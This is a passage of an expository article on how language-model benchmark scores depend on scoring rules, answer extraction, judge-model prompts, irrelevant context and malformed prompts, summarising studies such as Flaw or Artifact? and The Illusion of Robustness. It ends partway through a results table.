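LLaMA-65B scores highest under both scoring rules that use letters, but Falcon-40B scores highest when the program compares full options. Switching to full options lowers LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only three to four. The weakest models score higher after the switch, perhaps because they can't use the lettered format, as Biderman and colleagues found with GPT-NeoX-20B.

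The harness's prompt also left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", so the comparison does not isolate the scoring rule. Still, the original program and HELM also used slightly different prompts, and their scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models Hugging Face tested.

Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, but similar disputes continued. For a Gemini model, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) listed a score of 71.8% published by Google and one of 65.22% from outside researchers. Google's figure was hard to check because developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

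### How the pens question loses its point

Suppose a template tells the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The most probable first token is then "I", with a probability of, say, 0.96. A harness that uses log-likelihood scoring ignores "I" and compares the probabilities of the four letters as first tokens, even though the template puts the letter later. If those probabilities are 0.004 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.001 each for C and D, the harness records A. If the model had written out its reply, it would have given B a probability of perhaps 0.9 after "I have chosen option". If the template had ended in "Final answer:", the letter would have come next and the harness would have recorded B.

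A scoring rule can fail to find an answer in the reply, which is a parsing failure, or find one but fail to match it with the accepted answer, which is a matching error. Suppose the prompt asks the model to finish with "Final answer:" and a letter, and the reply ends "Final answer: B, because four packs cost 8 euros". The model used the marker as asked, but if the rule extracts everything after the colon and compares it with the accepted answer, "B", the strings won't match and the item will count as wrong.

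### Twelve templates and a judge model

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored the same models in two ways to find out how much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and three required free answers: MATH (mathematics), NarrativeQA (questions about long stories) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

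Each benchmark had 12 templates, produced with GPT-4o. Five of the multiple-choice templates include an instruction to answer with a set phrase such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and the other seven end in a cue such as "Response:" or "I select:". Eight label the options with letters and four with numbers.

Hua and colleagues computed the conventional scores using log-likelihood scoring on the multiple-choice questions and fixed rules on MATH and NarrativeQA. They then had the models write out replies and gave each reply to a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the question and the accepted answer. The judge only had to decide whether the reply matched the accepted answer, so it did not need to solve the question.

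The largest change they describe was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring its accuracy ran from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its mean was 90.3% and its standard deviation 0.5 points. The low end of the first range is no better than guessing, although the model could clearly answer most of the questions. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be an error. With 12 templates, a range of 17 points requires a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

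The order of the models became steadier too. The table shows the rank correlation between two templates, averaged over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

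For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures, because both cover only the four open models, while the last column adds the commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models average between 93.6% and 96.3% under the judge and the best open model averages 90.3%, so the commercial models largely rank above the open ones whatever the template. Including them raises the correlation even if the order of models with similar scores is no more stable.

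The case is weakest on GPQA, where the correlation averaged 0.50 even with a judge. With four models, swapping first with second and third with fourth still gives a correlation of 0.60, so the order often changed substantially.

The MATH result complicates the claim that judge models are the remedy, because the conventional rule there gives rankings as steady as the judge's. That rule simplifies each expression and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the accepted answer. The NarrativeQA rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit against "50 years". (For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives a correlation of 0.40, while its table gives 0.59.) The instability seems to come from crude rules rather than from rules in general.

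For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues replaced log-likelihood scoring with written replies marked by a judge. They did not test a good extraction rule on the same replies, so much of the improvement may come from dropping log-likelihood scoring, which a tester can do without a judge.

The same change helped older models. Llama-2-7B's standard deviation across paraphrased prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and an early Mistral-7B's fell from 3.9 to 1.0. So recent training is probably not why the newer models look steady when a judge scores them.

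If scoring rules create much of the instability, some of the evidence for prompt sensitivity looks weaker, because Sclar and colleagues relied on probability ranking or on a strict check of how the reply began. The separator experiments by Su and colleagues are harder to attribute to scoring. They also used log-likelihood scoring for the open models, but their worked examples gave the model a pattern to follow, and their list-lookup test suggests that the separator affects the model itself.

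### What people found in the replies

Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies. For each benchmark, they drew 50 questions and took one model's replies under all 12 templates. Three students marked every reply against the accepted answer, which produced 10,800 marks. Disagreements were settled by majority vote.

For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, 86% for ARC-Challenge, 80% for OpenbookQA, 68% for MATH, 66% for NarrativeQA and 52% for GPQA. Hua and colleagues take this as confirmation that templates barely affect correctness. But for about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half on GPQA, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Rigid scoring can't explain those changes, because people had read the replies.

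This is a demanding test, since one odd reply in 12 is enough to fail it. A gentler measure is Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Across the templates it was between 0.67 and 0.79 on the individual benchmarks, which is substantial agreement but well short of complete.

Inconsistent marking may account for some of the changes on NarrativeQA, where agreement among the three students was only 0.69. It is a poor explanation for the changes on GPQA, where agreement was 0.91. On MATH, the researchers changed the worked examples along with the template, so the template's wording may not explain all of the changes.

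The human check supports using this judge for multiple-choice questions. The judge's agreement with the students' majority vote was at least 0.98 on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The high agreement on multiple-choice questions rules out the possibility that scores were steady there only because the judge called almost everything correct.

All of these experiments varied the template. They did not add typos to the questions or remove information from them, so they can't show that scoring rules explain the effects of damaged questions.

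### Extraction errors differ between models

Testers who let models write out their answers still have to extract them. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how this step affects the scores of 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They asked the models to finish with "Final answer:" and compared scores from a text-pattern rule with scores from a large judge model. The judge agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human labels. The table shows how many points some of the models lost when scored by the rule instead of the judge.

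| Model and task | Total loss | Parsing failures | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a text | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

On multiple-choice questions, the scoring rule did not hurt Gemma-3 27B, but it moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, describes a similar case. It compares three ways of marking MMLU answers and finds that Gemma-3 27B beats Qwen-3 32B when a text pattern marks the answers but loses to it when people or a judge model do. The pattern missed some answers because of styling such as bold or italic type.

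Scoring rules can also fail on number formats that differ between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a rule for multilingual maths questions that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "8.000" means eight thousand, so the rule would convert it to 8.

Careful answer extraction can reduce these errors. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) uses a main extraction rule and falls back on others when it fails. In a manual check of 500 replies, these rules extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) combines rules with a model. It searches each multiple-choice reply with five text patterns, then has GPT-4o-mini extract the letter, and uses the patterns' result only if the model returns no letter.

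Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show that r differs between models, but they kept the required reply format fixed. Mehta (2026) varied the format in *Format Sensitivity Index*, using 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The model had to reply with a bare answer, a JSON object (a common machine-readable format), labelled lines, labelled lines between special markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered every question five times in each format, giving 140,000 replies.

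Mehta defines a model's Format Sensitivity Index as the gap between its best and worst accuracy across the formats, and calculates the same gap for the share of replies that the extraction rule could parse. Both gaps are in percentage points here, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
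| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the prompt required JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, a row of symbols that marks the text after it as code. The scoring rule could read only 2.8% of all its replies to these prompts, so its accuracy score of 0.7% is a poor measure of how many questions it could answer.

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and format, the correlation between accuracy and readability was 0.825. Part of this correlation is built in, because Mehta counts every unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed the share of readable replies. A regression that allows for differences between models, benchmarks and formats is more informative, and in it each additional point of readability went with 0.82 points of accuracy. That is roughly what one would expect if the models got 82% of their newly readable answers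 right.

Some of the replies may have been unreadable because of the test's own length limit. Mehta limited every reply to 24 tokens, which is enough for a letter but rarely for reasoning followed by an answer, so the limit probably cut off many replies in that format before the answer. Unreadable replies also don't explain every change in accuracy, since some formats raised it even when nearly all replies were readable. Still, the study makes it more plausible that unreadable answer tags caused some of the larger drops in Brittlebench.

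### Is an unreadable answer a wrong answer?

Suppose the prompt for the pens question includes the instruction "Return a JSON object. No markdown", and the model puts the correct object inside a code fence. A teacher would mark it correct, but a shop's ordering program that expects bare JSON might crash. Whether the reply counts as a failure depends on what the score is meant to measure.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) defends counting such replies as wrong, arguing that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is important but argue that it should not affect measurements of knowledge or mathematical reasoning. *EuroLLM-22B* likewise recommends leaving minor formatting differences to tests designed for them, such as the instruction-following benchmark IFEval.

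Another option is to leave unreadable replies out of the calculation, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* does. They made up only 1.3% of the sample checked in that paper, and most either gave contradictory answers or buried the answer in thousands of tokens. The choice matters more when many replies are unreadable. If a model gives 70 readable right answers, 10 readable wrong ones and 20 unreadable replies, it scores 70% when the unreadable ones count as wrong and 87.5% when they are left out. If a person then finds 12 right answers among the 20, the score is 82%. Leaving out unreadable replies can also inflate the score of a model that tends to run out of space on the hardest questions.

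A format error is the model's fault only if the prompt stated the format. Phi-4 broke an explicit instruction, but a model that writes a German number in the German way is not at fault, and under log-likelihood scoring the model doesn't write a reply at all. Even when the model is at fault, a format error is evidence of how well it follows instructions and only weak evidence of whether it can calculate the price of 12 pens.

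### Judge models depend on their prompts too

A judge model is also a language model with a prompt, so using one may only move the sensitivity to wording into the judge's prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave each of five judge models five wordings of the same marking instruction. For example, one wording asks "Is the response understandable?" and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". With 12 datasets and several kinds of judgment, this came to 825 combinations.

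When the researchers ran an identical prompt five times, agreement was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the averages in its main table. Human markers given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Even the smaller drop, to 0.40, is large, and chance differences between runs explain little of it.

Marking an answer against a known correct one is the task closest to the one in Hua and colleagues' study. Average agreement on this task was 0.47, but it ranged from 0.20 with a Qwen3 model as judge to 0.85 with GPT-oss-120B. Subasic and colleagues also had a judge mark four models' answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and ranked the models under each wording. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.18 (Kendall's tau, which like Spearman's measure runs from −1 to 1), and models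 changed places in 43.3% of comparisons. Each ranking used 100 examples, so models that differed only slightly could easily have swapped order.

These judges gave marks from 1 to 5, whereas the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* only decided whether two answers matched. On a five-point scale, a change from 4 to 5 counts as a disagreement even if both marks mean the answer is acceptable. Judges with only two possible verdicts were steadier by one measure. Their verdict under the original wording matched the most common verdict across the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44.0% for judges using longer scales. If all five yes-or-no verdicts were random, the original would still match the most common one about 69% of the time, so 94.7% is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds.

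In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of the scale more directly. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two wordings of the instruction, and repeated each wording so that they could subtract the disagreement that occurs even when the wording stays the same. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same verdict on a statement's accuracy in 100% of repeats and in 95.6% of cases across the two wordings, so rewording reduced agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

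The average loss was 5.7 points for yes-or-no verdicts on factual accuracy and 18.1 points for 1-to-5 marks on the coherence of a summary. When the researchers reduced the coherence marks to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. More than half of the extra instability in that task therefore came from the number of possible marks. These judges had to assess whether a statement was true without an accepted answer to compare it with, which is probably harder than checking for a match. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have anyone independently confirm that their paired instructions meant the same thing, so some of the loss may reflect differences in meaning.

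Neither study overturns the result from Hua and colleagues, who kept the wording of the judge's instruction fixed for each benchmark, so a judge's sensitivity to that wording can't explain why scores differ between templates. The wording could still raise or lower all the scores, and by different amounts for different models. When the researchers tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge, the average scores of six of the seven models moved by no more than 0.2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 95.1% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own replies, and 95.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The researchers did not test other wordings of the judge's instruction.

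The choice of judge can matter far more than this. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had models mark MMLU answers as true or false, Qwen-3 14B agreed with the reference labels 98.6% of the time. The smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed 50.2% of the time, which is about chance level and much worse than the text-pattern rule's 88.1%.

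## The case that stable averages hide unstable answers

A benchmark score can barely move while some of the answers behind it switch between right and wrong, as in the human check by Hua and colleagues. If about as many answers improve as get worse, the score is still a fair summary of the model, but it doesn't help a user whose question the model now gets wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question about pens correctly in 50% of attempts and a question about trains in 70%. A tester adds irrelevant text to both prompts, and accuracy rises to 80% on the pens question but falls to 40% on the trains question. The changes are +30 and −30 points, so the average change is zero. The average absolute change, which ignores direction, is 30 points.

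Someone who asks one of the two questions at random has a 60% chance of a right answer with or without the irrelevant text. The flips matter more to someone who tests a particular question, finds that the model handles it well, and then relies on the model to answer it when other text surrounds it. If a travel company tested the trains question on its own and then let customers ask it at the end of a long chat, the model would answer correctly 40% of the time, down from the 70% measured in the test.

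### Twenty thousand characters of nonsense

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", excluding any English words. They combined these into ten passages of 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) each and put a passage before each benchmark question as a separate message. The passages don't change the question or add anything relevant to the answer.

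Zhang and colleagues used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 each from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult questions from many fields). They tested eight models with reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without nonsense and 20 times with it, with each nonsense passage used twice. A judge model marked the replies.

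For each item i, they compare the share of right answers in the two conditions:

Δᵢ = (average share right over the ten passages) − (share right without a passage)

Their first measure, instability, is the average absolute change over all N items:

I = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

It treats gains and losses alike. Their second measure, worst-tail degradation, covers only the tenth of the items that lost most. If Δ₍₁₎ is the most negative change, Δ₍₂₎ the next, and m is a tenth of N, rounded up, then

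W = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎) / m

In a hypothetical set of 500 items, 50 lose 40 points each, 50 gain 40 points each and 400 don't change. The average change is zero, the instability is 8 points and the worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

Both measures can miss some sensitivity because they use the size of Δᵢ, which is already an average over the ten passages. If five passages raise an item by 30 points and the other five lower it by 30, its Δᵢ is zero. The measures therefore capture the effect of having nonsense in the prompt, but much less of the effect of which passage is used.

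### Subtracting the effect of chance

Even if the nonsense had no effect, neither the absolute change nor the worst-tail degradation would be zero. A model with a 50% chance of answering an item correctly might get 9 of 20 replies right in one set and 12 of 20 in another. Two such sets of replies to an identical prompt differ by 12.5 points on average. These chance differences cancel out in the average change, where gains offset losses, but not in the absolute change. They inflate worst-tail degradation even more, because selecting the items with the largest losses also selects for bad luck.

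To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues simulated the experiment using only the 20 replies to the plain prompt. They drew from these replies at random to form one group representing the plain prompt and ten groups representing the ten passages. All the replies answered the same prompt, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, calculated both measures each time, and subtracted the averages from the measures in the real experiment.

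On MMLU-Pro, the correction for noise removed about half of each of GPT-5.5's raw figures, subtracting 2.2 points from an instability of 4.6 and 10.6 points from a worst-tail degradation of 20.6. The correction is approximate and probably removes too much. When an item truly loses 40 points, chance makes the measured loss slightly larger or smaller and adds almost nothing on average, but the method still subtracts for it.

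A separate check supports this. The researchers used half of the replies to pick the worst tenth of the items and the other half to measure how much performance on those items had dropped, so bad luck in the selection could not affect the measurement. This gave a slightly higher worst-tail degradation than the subtraction did in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro. The last three columns are in percentage points.

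| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
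| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its overall score did not change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 percentage points on a tenth of the questions. That chance hardly changed on most questions, and the tenth that gained most and the tenth that lost most accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change.

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Its score moved by less than one point on every benchmark, and its worst-tail degradation was never above 12.2. Mistral Large 3 had the highest worst-tail degradation on three of the four benchmarks. Its overall SimpleQA score fell by only 1.8 points, but its score on the worst tenth of the items fell by 51.6. Those losses alone would lower the overall score by about five points, so gains on other items must have offset most of them.

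The averages were not always stable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA. Random letters add no information about graduate-level science, so that gain presumably comes from a change in how the model answers. Low instability can also mean very little. GPT-4.1's was only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model initially got just 3.8% of the questions right, so it had few correct answers to lose.

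One pair of replies shows how a flip can happen. The prompt asked the model to choose the value of 22 / 2 + 9 from ten options and explain briefly. GPT-5.4 began both replies with the wrong option, "A. 19", before calculating anything. Without the nonsense, it then worked through the sum, reached 20 and corrected its answer to option H. With the nonsense, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its first answer.

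### Which questions flip

Zhang and colleagues found that different models flipped on almost entirely different questions, so a tester could not find the unstable questions once for every model and remove them or warn users about them. The correlation between two models' changes on individual items, averaged over all pairs of models, was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also compared each pair's lists of the worst-affected tenth of items on MMLU-Pro. On average, the items on both lists made up 9% of those on either, against 5% for two random lists.

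A correlation of zero could also mean that the changes on individual questions are mostly noise. To test this, the researchers split each model's replies in half at random and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. On MMLU-Pro this correlation averaged 0.73, so each model has its own reproducible set of fragile questions. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have measured at least 0.22.

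The effect of the prompt on individual items is therefore almost entirely specific to the model, so it is c rather than b in the earlier notation. But most of this effect cancels out within each model's score, so the ranking can stay the same even though individual answers change.

Three judge models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, but their flags were also unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's answers changed. The model's own uncertainty was a better predictor, as its answers tended to change more on questions it got right only some of the time. The correlation was a modest 0.21, with uncertainty and change measured on separate sets of replies. This fits the idea that small changes to a prompt make the model switch between answers that were almost equally likely, but uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy on a question would rise or fall.

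### Other kinds of irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues put 21,000 characters of random letters in front of questions because nonsense is the cleanest test, but nobody writes prompts like that. They therefore also tested GPT-5.4 with more natural material: random tokens from a real vocabulary, unrelated web pages, and a chat history in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Every kind produced instability. The chat history, which most resembles ordinary use, produced the most. Different kinds of text affected partly the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

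Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept rising as the passage grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also influenced which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A developer who tests with short stray text will therefore learn little about which questions will fail after a long passage.

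Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort removed most of its disadvantage against GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high did not reduce either model's worst-tail degradation. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, and most of its remaining failures came from misreading the problem or applying the wrong rule.

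Reasoning helped more here than in Brittlebench, where writing out the steps gave Claude little protection. The comparison is loose because the models and measures differ. Still, step-by-step work is more obviously a remedy for a slip such as 11 + 9 = 19 than for a misreading at the start. The corrected table above describes models with little or no reasoning, so it probably overstates the instability that users of reasoning models see.

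Zhang and colleagues also looked at when instability appears during training. Using MMLU with 1,000 tokens of nonsense, they tested copies of the open model Olmo-3-7B that its developers had published from many stages of training. Instability grew during pretraining as accuracy improved. It rose sharply when the training data changed for the next stage, then settled at a lower level. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised instability substantially but hardly changed accuracy, and further training on preferred replies raised both.

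Two other model families showed the same pattern. The conversational version of Gemma-4-12B scored 78.5% on MMLU against 58.5% for the base model, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points against 24.5. For these tests the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of sampling replies, which removes sampling noise. However, if fine-tuning makes a model more confident, each switch from one option to another changes that probability more, so some of the larger degradation may come from higher confidence rather than more frequent switching.

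### Easy questions that must go right every time

The nonsense experiment starts from questions that models often get wrong anyway. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on elementary questions, which a user would expect them always to get right. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. Some prompts are text-only and others include images.

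On single attempts, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. On family pass^4, a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated runs and across the prompts in a family, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that requires only one success in several attempts. The gap between the strict and lenient measures ranged from 7.6 points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 for the worst.

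Requiring several right answers at once lowers any success rate, so a gap alone doesn't show erratic behaviour. If a family required four right answers and errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the families. That is close to 85.8%, which would suggest that the measure adds little information beyond the 3% error rate.

However, the strict measure must require more than four right answers. A model that is wrong 4% of the time can fail at most 16% of groups of four, even if no two errors fall in the same group. The weakest of the five models failed the strict measure in 19.5% of cases. Rounding can't explain the difference, since an accuracy of 95.5% would still allow only 18%. The measure may require success on four runs of each of the four prompts, or 16 right answers, which fits the researchers' description.

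If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The five models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. This is fairly good news for users, because most kinds of simple question seem safe and it may be possible to find the weak spots. But about one family in seven failed the consistency test, a rate that can't be inferred from the 97% accuracy alone.

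The benchmark is also not a fair sample of simple questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers had to agree that a failure would look absurd. These rules suit a search for weak spots, but they make failures more common than among everyday questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the benchmark over six months. Google is inviting the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, so questions in later versions will be selected in a similar way.

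The results are also only partly relevant to altered prompts. Related prompts in a family can have different correct answers, so a model that solves one and fails another has not necessarily changed its answer to the same question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than it did with text. A model that makes such errors, such as miscounting mugs in a picture, may still handle misspelt text well.

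### Agents given reworded tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Zhang and colleagues point out that a flip is more dangerous in an agent, because one wrong step can trigger an irreversible action or mislead every later step. Their experiments used single questions, so they did not measure how such errors accumulate.

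In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web research and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. They used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each task. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

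Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well. How well they handled rewording that kept the meaning of the instructions varied much more, and many did worse. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems more serious than a paraphrase.

Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Because this ratio compares two averages, it can hide the kind of change that Zhang and colleagues set out to find. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks as originally worded, and rewording makes it fail 15 of those but succeed at 15 others, the ratio is 60/60 and the agent counts as perfectly robust. The differences that Rabanser and colleagues found between models are therefore differences in net loss, and the number of tasks whose outcome changed could be considerably higher.

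The researchers measured consistency on individual tasks only for the original wording, by running each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds three times gets 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Some tasks that fail after rewording would therefore also have failed on a second run of the original instructions. The prompt-robustness ratio does not correct for this, unlike the corrected measures in *The Illusion of Robustness*.

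## The case that some malformed prompts need a different answer

Most of the tests described so far treat a changed answer as a fault. That is right for typos or a remark about a green door, which don't change the correct answer. But if the price is missing from the pens question and the model still replies "8 euros", its answer is stable only because it made up the price. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) analyses such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked, in this case one where three pens cost 2 euros.

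What the model should do instead depends on how much of the question is left.

| Damage | What the model receives | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empty message | Nothing, or a few spaces | Invite the user to ask something |
| Gibberish | xq7 ;vRt 0pl#z wuu 9d~k | Say that the message is unreadable and ask for it again |
| Truncation | Pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much do | Ask for the rest of the question |
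| Missing price | Pens cost euros for 3. How much do 12 pens cost? | Ask for the price, or say that 12 pens cost four times as much as three |
| Contradiction | Pens cost 2 euros for 3. Three pens cost 5 euros. How much do 12 pens cost? | Point out the two prices, which give 8 and 20 euros |
| Impossible premise | On 31 June, pens cost 2 euros for 3. How much did 12 pens cost that day? | Point out that June has 30 days |

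Some of these verdicts are debatable. If the truncated message had stopped after "12 pens", most readers could complete it, and 8 euros would be the right answer. The impossible date doesn't affect the arithmetic. A user who mistyped the date wants to hear "8 euros", but one checking an invoice needs to know about the date. A reply that gives the sum and mentions the date would help both.

### Why accuracy favours a guess

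An ordinary evaluation harness gives a model no credit for noticing that a prompt is malformed. Under log-likelihood scoring, the model can't decline to answer, and a rule that extracts an answer letter will mark a reply wrong if it only points out that a price is missing from the question.

Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 items are missing a number needed to solve them, but the answer key is unchanged. Two models each get 80 of the 90 intact items right. One guesses on the damaged items and matches the key on an average of 2.5 of them, so its average score is 82.5%. The other flags all ten and scores 80%, so it ranks lower even though it handled the damaged items better.

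Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses k marks and abstention earns 0, then a model with a probability p of being right gains by answering when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k)

Ordinary accuracy has k = 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. With k = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This penalty helps with questions that are hard but intact. It doesn't help with the item with the missing price, because the key still lists B as correct, so the tester has to change the key to make abstention the accepted answer.

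*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that extra training alone won't make models abstain reliably and that benchmark scoring has to change. It says this claim would be refuted if training got a model below 10% error on a suitable abstention benchmark without any change to scoring.

### A graded test that includes unanswerable questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) combined harmless changes and unanswerable questions in one test. A language model altered 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K in seven ways: rewording, noise such as misspellings, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background, instructions that conflict with the task, and changes that make the question unanswerable. All but the last leave the numbers and the correct answer intact. Of 5,673 altered problems, 4,473 passed automatic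 checks that the meaning was unchanged or, for the last group, that the question had no answer.

The changes come in five levels. For five of the groups, Golsefid sets the level by measuring how much of the text has changed:

severity = 1 − 2M/T

Here M is the number of characters that match, in order, between the original and the altered text, and T is the combined length of the two. For "pens" and "pesn", M is 3 and T is 8, so the severity is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. If the program targets level 3 but the result measures as level 2, the test records level 2. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale for how explicit the conflict is.

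Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. That threshold is 78.4% for o4-mini, which got 98.0% of the unaltered problems right, and 57.8% for Phi-4-mini, which got 72.3% right.

The next table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered problems and its stability for each kind of change. Stability is accuracy weighted toward the texts that changed most. The collapse point, if any, is in brackets.

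| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
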